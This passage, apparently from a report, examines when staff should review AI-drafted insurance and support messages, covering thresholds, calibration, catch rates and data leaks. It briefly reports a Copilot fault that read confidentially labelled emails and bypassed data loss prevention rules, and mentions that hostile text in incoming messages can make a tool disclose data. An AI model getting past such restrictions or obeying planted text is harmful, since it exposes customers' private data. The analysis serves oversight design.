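If a check costs £1, an escaped error costs £60 and the catch rate is 0.7, checking a message saves an average of £42 times the probability that it is wrong. This exceeds the cost of the check when that probability is above 1/42, or about 2.4 per cent. The insurer should therefore check a message with a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, which saves £1.26 on average, but send one with a 2 per cent chance unread, because checking it would save only 84p. The confidence threshold for skipping review is about 97.6 per cent.

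Leaving out q would lower the threshold to 1.7 per cent and send handlers messages that are not worth checking. If handlers spoil 0.5 per cent of correct items and each spoiled item costs £60, the threshold rises from 2.4 to about 3.1 per cent.

Lonkar derives a similar rule for financial documents, assuming that a reviewed field has a fixed chance of still being wrong. The paper reports no experiments, but it shows mathematically that no single confidence threshold suits every field, because error costs and reviewer effectiveness differ. The invented figures below illustrate how much the threshold can vary.

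| Item and check | Cost of check | Loss from an error | Catch rate | Check if p exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Acknowledgement of a message | £1 | £5 | 0.7 | 29% |
| Request for documents | £1 | £60 | 0.7 | 2.4% |
| Refusal of a claim, draft read alone | £1 | £600 | 0.1 | 1.7% |
| Refusal of a claim, compared with the customer's message | £3 | £600 | 0.7 | 0.7% |

Comparing a draft refusal with the customer's message costs more than reading the draft alone, but it saves more overall. If 2 per cent of refusals are wrong, the comparison saves £5.40 per letter after the cost of checking, while reading the draft alone saves 20p.

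Selective review pays off when errors are concentrated in items the insurer can identify. Suppose 7,000 of the month's messages each have a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong and the other 3,000 contain the remaining 365 of the old tool's 400 errors. Checking only the 3,000 at a catch rate of 0.7 lets about 145 errors through, compared with 120 if handlers check everything. The extra 7,000 checks would cost £7,000 and prevent about 25 errors, saving roughly £1,500. If every message had the same chance of being wrong, then under the rule the insurer would check all of them or none.

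A team that doesn't have time to check every item above the threshold can rank them by the expected saving per minute of a handler's time and work down the list.

L is usually the hardest number in the calculation to estimate. An insurer can estimate what it costs to reissue a letter, but it is much harder to put a price on the distress of a wrongly refused claim. Some organisations therefore exempt certain items from the calculation. SwiftCase, a British company that sells casework software, lets its product answer some emails automatically. In *The email the AI answers on its own*, the company's founder, Sykes (2026), explains that complaints, emails with a negative tone and critically urgent messages always go to a person, however confident the software is. Sykes reasons that even a perfectly understood complaint can be too serious to risk answering wrongly.

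An organisation also needs enough evidence before it lets items skip review, because finding no errors in a sample does not show that there are none. Under Lonkar's exact formula, an organisation needs about 2,995 independent items without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. By the same formula, the insurer would need 125 error-free messages to show that a category falls below the 2.4 per cent threshold, and about 1,260 for a threshold of 0.24 per cent. Messages that share a template or a sender are not fully independent, so the insurer would need more than these figures.

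### Turning a confidence score into a probability

The rule needs the true probability that an item is wrong, and a tool's confidence score may not reflect it. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the tool is right, so that about 98 per cent of the messages scored 0.98 are correct. Suppose the tool gives a group of messages a 1 per cent chance of being wrong when the true figure is 5 per cent. The insurer lets them skip review and saves £1 per message, but loses the £2.10 per message that review would have saved by preventing errors.

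Confidence scores that are too low also waste money on unnecessary reviews. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) tested a system that looks for surface defects in images of manufactured parts and sends any image with a confidence score below 0.90 to a person. The system sent 237 of 270 images for review. Of these, 223 had scores between 0.60 and 0.90, averaging about 0.80, and the system had classified all 223 correctly.

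SwiftCase's score runs from 0 to 1 but is not a probability. It is a weighted sum of eleven measures, including how complete the extracted details are, how urgent the email is and how often the sender has been in touch. The software acts alone at 0.85 or above and passes everything else to a handler, but a score of 0.85 does not mean that 15 per cent of such replies are wrong. Urgency lowers the score because errors in urgent cases cause greater losses, so the score combines p with L. Sykes acknowledges that the weights reflect the company's assumptions and advises firms to gather evidence from their own email before relying on the score.

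A confidence score has to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as be calibrated. If the insurer's tool gave every message a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, the score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between messages. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several scores for a small open model answering questions, mostly about short passages. The model's stated confidence was better calibrated, with an average gap between score and accuracy of 0.07, compared with 0.22 for a separate predictor trained on the model's internal state. But the stated confidence took only eight different values across 10,705 answers, and no threshold on it produced a group of answers that was 95 per cent correct. The trained predictor could release 62 per cent of the answers at that accuracy.

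A simple rescaling then cut the trained predictor's gap from 0.22 to 0.006. Rescaling corrects the numbers without changing the order of the answers, so it could not fix the stated confidence.

Jin and colleagues found a similar contrast on business documents. When they required that no more than 10 per cent of automatically approved fields be wrong, they could approve between 0.1 and 7 per cent of the fields using the models' own confidence signals. With a score that also used legibility, the position of the value on the page and agreement with a second model, they could approve 49 to 72 per cent. A 10 per cent error rate is far too high for the invented insurer, and a stricter limit would send more fields to handlers. The limit is also an average over all approved fields, so the least certain ones can have an error rate above 10 per cent, whereas the insurer's rule applies to each item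 separately.

A threshold that works today can fail when the mail changes. At a fixed threshold, 5 per cent of the answers released by Alves and Vermeersch's predictor were wrong on the kind of questions it had trained on, compared with 12 per cent on six new sets. Part of the increase arose because the question-answering model was also less accurate on the new sets. An insurer that launches a product or redesigns a form would face the same risk and need to recalibrate.

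### From approval to automation at T-Tech

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a company moving from approval of every message to selective review. The company, T-Tech, built a system for the operators of a bank's Russian-language support chat. The paper describes three stages, and T-Tech can take a new type of request through them in about two weeks.

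In the logging stage, which typically lasts a week, the system records what operators see and do. A model with seven billion parameters learns from these records to predict the operator's next step, such as opening a procedure, filling in a field or writing to the customer. In tests, it chose the right type of action 79 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the best general-purpose model, which was given only written instructions.

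In the copilot stage, the model proposes steps to operators during live chats. It carries out harmless steps such as navigation by itself, but an operator must approve critical ones, such as sending a message or closing the chat. Operators who reject a suggestion do the step themselves, and the system records the rejection and the correction.

Over one week, operators accepted 86.73 per cent of suggested clicks and 91.7 per cent of suggested transfers to a colleague, but only 50.81 per cent of suggested messages. Annotators studied samples from 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37.2 per cent of the rejected suggestions were acceptable, for example when an operator wanted a softer tone or made an optional extra check. They attributed 43.2 per cent of the rejections to model errors. The rest came from technical limits, such as images the model could not read, and from rarer causes.

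In the selective stage, a second model, the *critic*, estimates whether an operator would accept each critical step. T-Tech trained it on the acceptances and rejections from the copilot stage. If the critic's score is above a threshold, the system carries out the step. Otherwise, an operator takes over. At first, a person still reviews the final step of every session. T-Tech sets the threshold so that operators would accept a target share of the automated steps, such as 90 per cent. In offline tests, the critic's precision was 74.68 per cent, compared with 70.84 per cent for the first model's own confidence, so a 90 per cent target would require a stricter threshold than the tests used.

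T-Tech then ran three randomised tests on live customers:

| Comparison | Customers per group | Operator time per customer | Reported change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operators alone, then selective automation | 15,500 | 227.37 s to 139.15 s | −39% |
| Older scripted chatbot, then selective automation | 77,000 | 124.67 s to 104.72 s | −16% |
| Mandatory final approval, then automatic completion | 17,000 | 187.66 s to 150.13 s | −25% |

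The third result does not match its own figures. A fall from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds is 20 per cent, which is outside the reported confidence interval of 23 to 28 per cent. Dividing the difference by the lower number gives 25 per cent. The test still suggests that removing the final approval saves substantial time.

The system completed 45 per cent of sessions without an operator. That figure includes sessions in which the customer never replied to the system, so some of those customers may have given up. Automated sessions also count as zero operator time, so part of the 39 per cent saving comes from people no longer looking at the work.

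To check whether quality suffered, trained evaluators scored 400 chats a day from 0 to 100, without knowing how each had been handled. They used the same form as for ordinary staff and found no statistically significant change in correctness. This is better evidence than most companies offer, but it does not establish that the error rate stayed the same. Borovkov and colleagues chose the sample size to estimate a day's average score to within about three points. A few serious errors could leave that average almost unchanged, particularly if most other chats improved slightly.

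The paper also contradicts itself about whether a person must approve messages. Its ethics statement requires explicit human approval before the system sends one, but in its description of the selective stage, the system carries out any critical step the critic approves, including sending messages. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the automated sessions included messages that nobody had read.

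### What the critic learns when operators accept mistakes

T-Tech's critic predicts whether operators will accept a suggestion, which is only a proxy for whether it is correct. Suppose that 15 per cent of one kind of suggestion are wrong, and that operators catch 40 per cent of those errors and never reject a correct suggestion. They accept 94 per cent of all the suggestions (the 85 per cent that are right and 9 per cent that are wrong). That meets a 90 per cent target, so the critic would learn to let them through without review. Now suppose that only 5 per cent of another kind of message are wrong, but operators like to reword them. If operators catch 80 per cent of the errors and reject 30 per cent of the correct messages, they accept about 68 per cent. These messages would stay under review, even though they are wrong a third as often as the suggestions the critic lets through.

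Errors that operators cannot see are therefore the most likely to be automated. Once the system acts without human review, the company will learn of them only from complaints or from audits of unreviewed items.

The copilot stage makes this more likely, because accepting takes one action and rejecting means doing the step by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people who labelled data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

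It is less clear how much this harms a model trained on the results. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students labelled posts with suggestions from a model that kept learning from their answers. The students' acceptance rates diverged once the updates began, and the paper warns that those who accept wrong suggestions may reinforce them. By contrast, the domain experts in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) mostly noticed when labels filled in by the system were wrong, and the study concludes that such suggestions are unlikely to cause much bias. However, the experts took less initiative in adding their own labels, which a model could learn most from.

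Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this problem. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) repeatedly retrained an image classifier on data that included its own labels. When the model supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, its accuracy rose by 1.6 per cent because it had more data to learn from, but its bias towards labelling images as dogs also grew by 0.8 per cent. The increase in bias was small, and the study used images rather than customer messages.

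T-Tech has since stopped treating operators' replies as the right answer in at least one of its systems, an agent that answers questions about a referral programme. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) checked 8,680 factual claims from operators' past replies against the company's rules and customer records, and could fully verify only about three quarters. Many of the rest were probably true, since about half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. The team rewarded the new agent for covering the verified claims and for making statements that its sources supported.

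This agent writes to customers without an operator's approval. In a randomised test it closed 80.8 per cent of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3 per cent for the older bot. Experts who reviewed 722 segments of its conversations found critical errors in 0.7 per cent, and in a separate comparison they found at least one error of any kind in 9.3 per cent of interactions. At the 0.7 per cent rate, if a critical error cost £60, checking a conversation would save the invented insurer only 29p on average, less than the £1 the check costs. If a critical error cost £600, the check would save £2.94, so a handler should read each reply before it is sent.

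## How well do people catch errors in extracted data and drafted messages?

The rule for deciding which items to check depends on the catch rate, which the invented insurer has so far only assumed. Catch rates vary widely across experiments on human checking. Students who retyped simple data left almost no errors behind, while inexperienced radiologists corrected only about a fifth of the wrong suggestions they received. Neither task is similar enough to checking a claims inbox for the insurer to use its figure. The experiments are more useful for comparing ways of checking and for explaining why some common workplace statistics are poor measures of the catch rate.

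### Comparing by eye or typing again

A handler who compares an extracted field with the customer's message by eye is doing what researchers call *visual checking*. The main alternative is *double entry*, in which a person retypes the data from the original and software marks every value that differs. Kimberly Barchard, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has compared the two methods in several experiments with students.

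Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, asked 195 undergraduates to enter 30 sheets of data. Some typed everything once, some typed it once and then checked it by eye, and the rest used double entry. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry (2,958 per cent more). Visual checking was not significantly better than typing the data once without checking it.

Visual checking may work better than this result suggests, because these students were looking for mistakes in their own typing. Someone who has misread a figure may misread it the same way when checking. The team's later experiments are more relevant to a handler, who reviews values that a tool produced. In those experiments, the researchers entered the data themselves and planted errors for the students to find.

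Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011), in *Check It*, reported early results from 38 students. Each student checked 20 sheets of 34 entries each, 680 in all, and corrected any errors they noticed. For some students, a member of the research team read the paper sheet aloud while the student followed on the screen.

| Method | Students | Wrong values left, on average | Share of the 680 values |
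|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Double entry | 19 | 0.47 | 0.07% |
| Reading aloud with a partner | 7 | 1.14 | 0.17% |
| Visual checking | 12 | 12.42 | 1.83% |

The difference between visual checking and double entry was statistically significant even in this small sample. However, *Check It* does not give the number of planted errors, so its figures measure escaped errors, not the catch rate. The visual checkers would have caught about 75 per cent of the errors if the researchers planted 50, but only 38 per cent if they planted 20.

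*Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) reported the largest experiment, with 412 students, and added a method in which students read the original aloud to themselves. Double entry was again substantially more accurate than the other methods, and substantially slower. Solo reading aloud was faster than double entry but beat visual checking on only one type of data.

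The larger sample also changed the team's advice. In 2011, Johnson and colleagues told researchers to avoid visual checking and use either double entry or reading aloud with a partner. By 2019, the partner method had often done worse than reading aloud alone, and Barchard and colleagues recommended visual checking or reading aloud alone for anyone who could not use double entry. The experiments have continued to support double entry, but the evidence against visual checking has weakened.

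Double entry can fail when people resolve mismatches. Whenever students in the double-entry group made errors, they had made the two versions match each other, sometimes by putting a new error into the data. Suppose the tool correctly extracts a policy number ending in 3817 and the handler types 3877 by mistake. When the software marks the mismatch, the handler changes the tool's number to 3877, so the two versions agree but are both wrong. Barchard and colleagues suggest that a new person could resolve the mismatches, and that whoever does it should check the original sheet.

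At a claims desk, double entry would mean that a handler types the date of loss from the customer's message without seeing the tool's version. Doing this for every field would lose much of the time that extraction saves. For a few important fields, it might catch errors that a comparison by eye would miss, because the handler must first work out which date in the message is the date of loss. The experiments did not test this benefit, because the students copied values from structured sheets and did not have to interpret a customer's message.

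### Do slower checkers find more errors?

*Full speed ahead* (Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues, 2016) examined whether students who spent longer checking data ended up with more accurate data. Across 154 students and four checking methods, the correlation between time and accuracy was 0.14, which was not statistically significant. With a correlation of that size, differences in time would account for about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

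Although the overall relationship between time and accuracy was weak, the least accurate students had spent very little time, and those who had spent the most time were very accurate. Many students corrected every error, which left little room for extra time to improve accuracy. The analysis also pooled the four methods, and double entry is both slower and more accurate, so some of the weak relationship may come from the method rather than from greater care.

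A manager at the insurer could therefore treat very fast approvals as a warning sign, but shouldn't assume that a handler who takes twice as long catches more errors. The students also had an easier task than the handler, because they worked without distractions from perfectly legible sheets, mostly on short codes and numbers. Angosta and colleagues expect time to matter more for harder material, such as unfamiliar names and addresses, which are common in a claims inbox.

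### How often do people get data wrong without AI?

If staff used to make mistakes in 2 per cent of fields, switching to an AI tool is an improvement if 1 per cent of fields are still wrong after review, even if reviewers catch only a small share of the tool's errors. Making this comparison requires knowing the error rate for human work, which depends heavily on the task.

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* brings together 93 papers published from 1978 to 2008 and separates four methods: taking data from medical records, optical scanning, typing data once and typing it twice. An insurer also needs separate error rates for different tasks. Typing a policy number from a form is data entry, while working out the date of loss from a customer's account of a flood is closer to taking facts from a patient's notes.

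Even in plain data entry, error rates can vary greatly from office to office. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a four-site research project in which staff entered the data twice and a supervisor confirmed and corrected the errors this exposed. The table shows the sites with the lowest and highest error rates.

| Site | Values entered | Wrong values | Share wrong | Participants whose data had an error |
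|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gambissara | 1,432,503 | 212 | 0.015% | 123 of 1,566 |
| Dioro | 1,058,853 | 22,479 | 2.12% | 678 of 1,533 |

The error rate at Dioro was more than 140 times the rate at Gambissara. Errors at Dioro were also clustered, averaging 33 per affected participant, compared with fewer than two at Gambissara. Clusters of that size look more like a problem with whole forms than scattered typing mistakes, although the counts alone cannot establish the cause. An insurer that used another company's data-entry error rate as its baseline could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

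The project reports a final error rate of zero at all four sites, which means staff had corrected every error that double entry exposed. Double entry would not have exposed a mistake that appeared in both versions of a value.

People make more errors when they have to interpret what they read. Researchers who combine the results of earlier studies have to extract those results from published articles, which is more like reading a claims letter than copying a form. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimate that a person working alone makes errors at a rate of about 30 per cent, regardless of experience. The estimate counts even small discrepancies from the reference answer, so many of these errors may have been harmless. The paper also mentions pilot data in which less experienced people did make more errors and numerical results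 caused the most trouble. The finding about numerical results is probably more useful to the insurer than the 30 per cent estimate.

A language model can do well at this kind of extraction. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model's extractions matched those of human reviewers for 92.4 per cent of the data, and 5.2 per cent of the data it extracted was wrong. This error rate is not directly comparable with the 30 per cent for people, because the two figures come from different material and possibly different definitions of an error.

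The 5.2 per cent figure describes the tool's output before human review, so it doesn't measure what share of errors people catch. The study proposes using the model as a second reviewer alongside a person, rather than having a person check the model.

The model and the human reviewers disagreed on 7.6 per cent of the data, but the model was wrong on only 5.2 per cent. If both figures refer to the same set of data, the reviewers were wrong in some of the disagreements, and a handler who overruled the tool in every disagreement would replace some correct values with wrong ones.

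### What clinicians do with AI drafts

Checking drafted messages is harder to study than checking extracted data. A reply can be good in many ways, so researchers have no single correct version to score it against. The studies of doctors' inboxes mainly record how clinicians use the drafts, how much they edit them and how long they take.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, all from the United States. In 16, researchers tested the drafts outside live clinical work. The other seven took place in working clinics, where GPT-4 wrote drafts inside Epic, a widely used medical records system. The clinician sees the draft below the patient's message and clicks to start with either the draft or a blank reply.

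In early trials of AI-drafted replies, clinicians usually started with a blank reply instead of the draft. In a 2023 pilot at Stanford, 162 clinicians started with the draft 20 per cent of the time on average. In another trial, with 21,323 drafts, the figure was 12 per cent. In a third, it was 17.5 per cent among 27 physicians and 35.8 per cent in a follow-up that added 17 nurses. Clinicians in that trial used only 2.6 per cent of the drafts with minimal or no edits.

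More recent results are mixed. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), from a hospital that does not work in English, reports that clinicians started with the draft in 58 per cent of cases. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, counted 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that use was still low in live pilots and that nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. The two reviews come from largely the same team and cover overlapping years, so the second is more an update of the first than an independent confirmation.

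These figures describe the software of 2023 to 2025, and clinicians may use drafts from newer models more often. Discarding drafts affects the catch rate, because a doctor who dislikes a draft and starts again avoids all its errors without having to find them. The drafts that doctors edit are therefore the better ones. An insurer that expects its handlers to work from every draft would lose this protection, because they would have to find the errors in the worst drafts too.

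### What remains after editing

Starting with a draft can change what a person writes. Hu and colleagues include a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which six radiation oncologists worked on 100 invented messages from cancer patients. The study compared the doctors' unaided replies, GPT-4's drafts, and replies that combined the two. The drafts and the combined replies were longer than the unaided ones, and the doctors' replies became more consistent with AI assistance. The drafts gave patients more education and fewer direct instructions to act.

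This suggests that editors keep much of the draft's approach. Consistency would suit an insurer that wants customers with the same question to get the same answer, provided the answer is right. If the draft leaves out a question the handler would have asked, consistency means every customer gets the same incomplete reply.

About 7 per cent of the GPT-4 drafts in Chen and colleagues' study posed a risk of severe harm or death if a patient received them. Hu and colleagues list helpfulness, harm, length, content and the doctors' own sense of efficiency as outcomes, but not the share of those drafts that the oncologists made safe, which would be the most useful figure here. If the oncologists had made 80 per cent of the dangerous drafts safe, one or two patients in every 100 would still have received a dangerous reply.

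There is also evidence that editing improves drafts. In another of the simulated studies, 13 retina specialists took part in a comparison of answers to 21 common questions about eye conditions. Answers that combined an expert's work with GPT-4's scored best overall for information quality, ahead of those from experts or AI systems alone. The result shows what a person and a tool can achieve together on a small set of test questions, but not how often busy staff with a full inbox would achieve it.

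### An edit rate is not a catch rate

Organisations can easily count how many drafts their staff change, because the software keeps both versions. But staff edit for taste as well as to fix errors, so this *edit rate* doesn't prove that the check is working. T-Tech's operators, for example, rejected some acceptable suggestions because they wanted a softer tone.

Suppose two teams at the invented insurer each review 1,000 drafts, 40 of which contain a single error. Handlers on the first team like to rewrite replies in their own words. Handlers on the second team leave the wording alone but compare each draft with the customer's message and the policy.

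| | Team that rewords | Team that compares |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drafts edited | 600 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts among those edited | 30 | 32 |
| Errors corrected | 16 | 32 |
| Edit rate | 60% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong drafts sent | 24 | 8 |

The team that rewords drafts edits 12 times as many as the other team but catches half as many errors. In 14 cases, its handlers edited a draft that contained an error without correcting the error. A manager who saw only the edit rates would probably think this team was the better reviewer.

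An edit rate can at least set a ceiling on the catch rate. Handlers cannot correct a draft without changing it, so they cannot correct more wrong drafts than they edit. If *E* is the edit rate and *e* is again the tool's error rate, then:

catch rate ≤ E/e

A low edit rate can show that handlers are missing errors. If the tool gets 4 per cent of drafts wrong and handlers edit only 1 per cent, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. A high edit rate is less informative, because when staff change nearly every draft, as the clinicians in the live pilots did, the catch rate could be anything up to 100 per cent.

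The amount of editing does not show how well people check a draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* measures editing with ROUGE-1, a score based on the individual words two texts share. Among physicians who kept more than a tenth of the draft, the score was 0.86, which the study interprets as 86 per cent of the draft surviving in the final message. That is good evidence that these physicians found the drafts useful, but they could have kept this much whether they checked the drafts very well or very poorly.

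The number of words a handler changes in a draft doesn't measure whether they caught its errors. If a 100-word draft gives the policyholder's excess as £250 when it should be £350, a handler who corrects only that figure prevents an error by changing one word. Another handler could rewrite 30 words of the greeting and closing and still leave the wrong figure in place.

The same objection applies to acceptance rates and quality ratings. Hu and colleagues sort the measures in their 23 studies into five groups: information, communication, users' opinions, use and efficiency, and combined judgements such as appropriateness. A study can report good results in all five without counting how many of the tool's errors the clinicians found. To count them, researchers or managers need seeded errors or independently established correct answers.

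### Does reviewing a draft take less time than writing?

The Stanford pilot found no change in the time clinicians spent reading messages or writing replies, but workload and exhaustion scores fell among the 73 who completed the surveys. A later study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024), covered 122 physicians. Those with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent significantly longer replies.

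At the hospital where clinicians used 58 per cent of the drafts, physicians who kept a substantial part of a draft finished writing significantly sooner than those who started from nothing or deleted nearly all of the draft. But more time passed between opening the message and starting the reply, as work shifted from writing to reading, and total time in the inbox hardly changed.

New York University's engineering school has since reported, in *NYU Tandon's AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, that drafts shortened responses by about 20 seconds per message. This implies that a reply took a little under five minutes without a draft. The school warns that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset the gain.

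The same saving on each of the invented insurer's 10,000 messages would free about 56 hours a month. But if a handler takes 30 seconds to open the policy and find the right clause, doing so for two out of three messages would use up all the time saved. An insurer that wants to keep the saving therefore has a reason to skip those checks.

It is also unclear from the timings why clinicians spent longer reading. They may have been checking the draft against the patient's record, which would make the extra time a safeguard. Or they may simply have had more to read, since AI drafts tend to be longer than clinicians' own replies, in which case the extra time would be a drawback.

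Time savings measured in medicine are a poor guide to the savings in an insurance office. A doctor often has to make a clinical decision before answering, and a draft does little to speed that up. An insurance handler who sends the same list of required documents many times a day could save more time, especially if they used to type it out. The split between reading and writing time should carry over better, because any handler has to read a draft before approving it.

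### Does experience protect against wrong suggestions?

The clearest measurements of how people respond when an AI system is wrong come from diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments in which researchers knew which suggestions were false.

The best-known study is by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

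| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a catch rate, because a radiologist who gave the correct rating had overruled a false suggestion. The most experienced group's rate was more than double the beginners', but even that group rated more than half of these images incorrectly. The middle group did only slightly better than the beginners, so a few years in the job may offer little protection against false suggestions.

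The percentages should not be applied outside the experiment. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, far more than from a system in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The task also differs from most of a handler's work, because a handler who doubts a policy number can look it up, while a radiologist who doubts a rating has to look harder at the same image. The experiment is a better guide to questions of judgement, such as whether a customer's description of the damage fits an exclusion in the policy. On those questions, the insurer would be unwise to assume that its senior staff will recognise a confident wrong answer.

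Experienced people can also make errors of omission. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so Sánchez treats the result as an early signal. If something similar happens at a claims desk, a handler reviewing the tool's list of nine stolen items would be less likely to notice that a tenth was missing than one who had made the list from the customer's letter.

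One trial used errors in text, which makes it closer to a review of drafted messages. Researchers gave 44 physicians six written cases and let them consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers put serious clinical errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Physicians in that group reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial scored the quality of their reasoning, so it doesn't show what share of the errors they caught.

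In another experiment, identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A handler could be misled just as easily by a colleague's draft as by an AI's, so an insurer that wants to know whether AI has made its letters riskier should measure how well its staff checked each other's work before it introduced AI.

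Reviewers have to recognise when the tool is right as well as catch its errors. In a randomised trial of 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent on difficult diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent, so the physicians who had access to it often failed to benefit from its better answers.

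Sánchez offers an explanation that nobody has yet tested directly. A doctor can quickly inspect a spot that software has marked on a scan, but checking a diagnosis that a model proposes in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making it from scratch. Similarly, a claims handler can confirm a policy number by glancing at the customer's message, but has to decide the claim again to confirm that a refusal is right.

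## Which data leaks does a check before sending stop?

A handler who checks a reply can stop only the leaks that sending it would cause. By the time the handler sees the draft about the flooded kitchen, the policyholder's details have already passed through several systems, and the handler cannot recall them.

### Where the data can escape

The tool combines the customer's message, facts from her file and approved passages into a *prompt*, the text the insurer sends to the model. The model's supplier processes the prompt and returns a draft, and the insurer's software usually logs both.

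| Point | What could leak in the example | Can the handler's check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collection into the prompt | The tool adds her bank details, which the reply doesn't need | No |
| Transfer to the model supplier | Somebody at the supplier reads her message without permission | No |
| Retrieval from customer files | The tool opens another customer's file and copies it into the prompt | No, but the handler can keep the details out of the reply |
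| Logs | Technical staff can open a full copy of the prompt and the draft | No |
| Reviewer's screen | The handler sees her medical notes while checking a plumber's bill | No |
| Draft | The reply contains another customer's details or an internal note | Yes |
| Attachment | The tool attaches another claimant's damage report | Yes, by opening the file |
| Recipient field | The reply goes to her former husband | Yes, by checking who uses the address |

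An insurer can lawfully hire a supplier to process its mail, so not every copy is a leak. But each copy gives more people or systems a chance to see the data, and the handler can't see most of these copies.

### What the draft doesn't show

A reviewer cannot tell from a drafted letter which case details the tool sent to the model. The input can be much longer than the letter. At the Crown Prosecution Service, the drafting tool sent its model an average of about 1,845 tokens per request, roughly 21 for every token the model wrote, though much of that input was probably instructions and template text.

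Correcting a mistake doesn't undo these transfers either. Suppose the handler notices that the tool has opened the wrong customer's file, discards the draft and runs the tool again. The policyholder will receive a reply without the other customer's data, but the log will still contain the first prompt, which includes her message and the other customer's file.

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows how a tool can get past a restriction without any user doing anything wrong. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that the fault came to light on 21 January 2026. Copilot was summarising emails with confidentiality labels in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot bypassed data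 loss prevention policies, the rules companies set to keep sensitive material away from particular software. Microsoft blamed "a code issue", according to Windows Central, and began to roll out a fix in early February.

How serious this was depends on what counts as a leak. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that Microsoft considered the error a "non-issue". Copilot was summarising messages in the user's own folders, not sending one customer's details to another. However, the companies had labelled those messages to keep automated tools away, and the labels did not work. CPO Magazine also says it is unclear when the summaries began, so a company could not easily tell which emails Copilot had read.

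Some drafting tools save their replies as drafts in the employee's mailbox. If a handler finds another customer's details in a draft and leaves it unsent in the Drafts folder, no customer receives it, but a second AI tool with access to the mailbox could still read it. The Sent folder can also hold customer data, because replies often quote the customer's message underneath.

Hostile text in an incoming message can also cause a tool to disclose information before anyone reviews its output.

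### Mail that goes to the wrong person

Office workers sent messages to the wrong people long before they had AI tools. An insurer can't judge whether a drafting tool has made these errors more or less common without knowing how often they happened before.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, publishes the nearest thing to a national count. In 2024/25, the most common type of incident that organisations reported was emailing, posting or faxing personal information to the wrong person. According to Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit*, this accounted for just over 18 per cent of 12,412 breach reports, or a little over 2,200.

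Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025) gives a higher share, 21 per cent, for misdirected email alone between October and December 2024. That quarter is in the same financial year, and the figure excludes post and fax, so if anything it should be lower. Either the quarter was unusual or incidents were classified differently in the two counts.

The total has since risen to 17,431 reports in 2025/26, 40 per cent more than the year before, according to the ICO's *Performance overview*, which does not break it down by type of incident. In Guernsey, which has its own regulator, the ODPA, misdirected email was still the most common type of breach in the first quarter of 2026 (*Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics*).

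None of these figures is a rate per message, because nobody counts the messages that went to the right person. The national count also misses many misdirected messages. The ICO (2024) warns that its data covers only breaches that organisations discovered and reported, and that its staff assign each one to a single best-fit type. The data mostly reflects what the organisation said in its first report. Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues note in *The ICO at a turning point* that the ICO formally investigated only 2 per cent of breach reports in 2025/26.

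The ICO figures show that people who send mail by hand often get the recipient wrong, but those figures cannot serve as the insurer's baseline. The insurer would have to count its own misdirected replies for several months before introducing the tool, and keep counting the same way afterwards.

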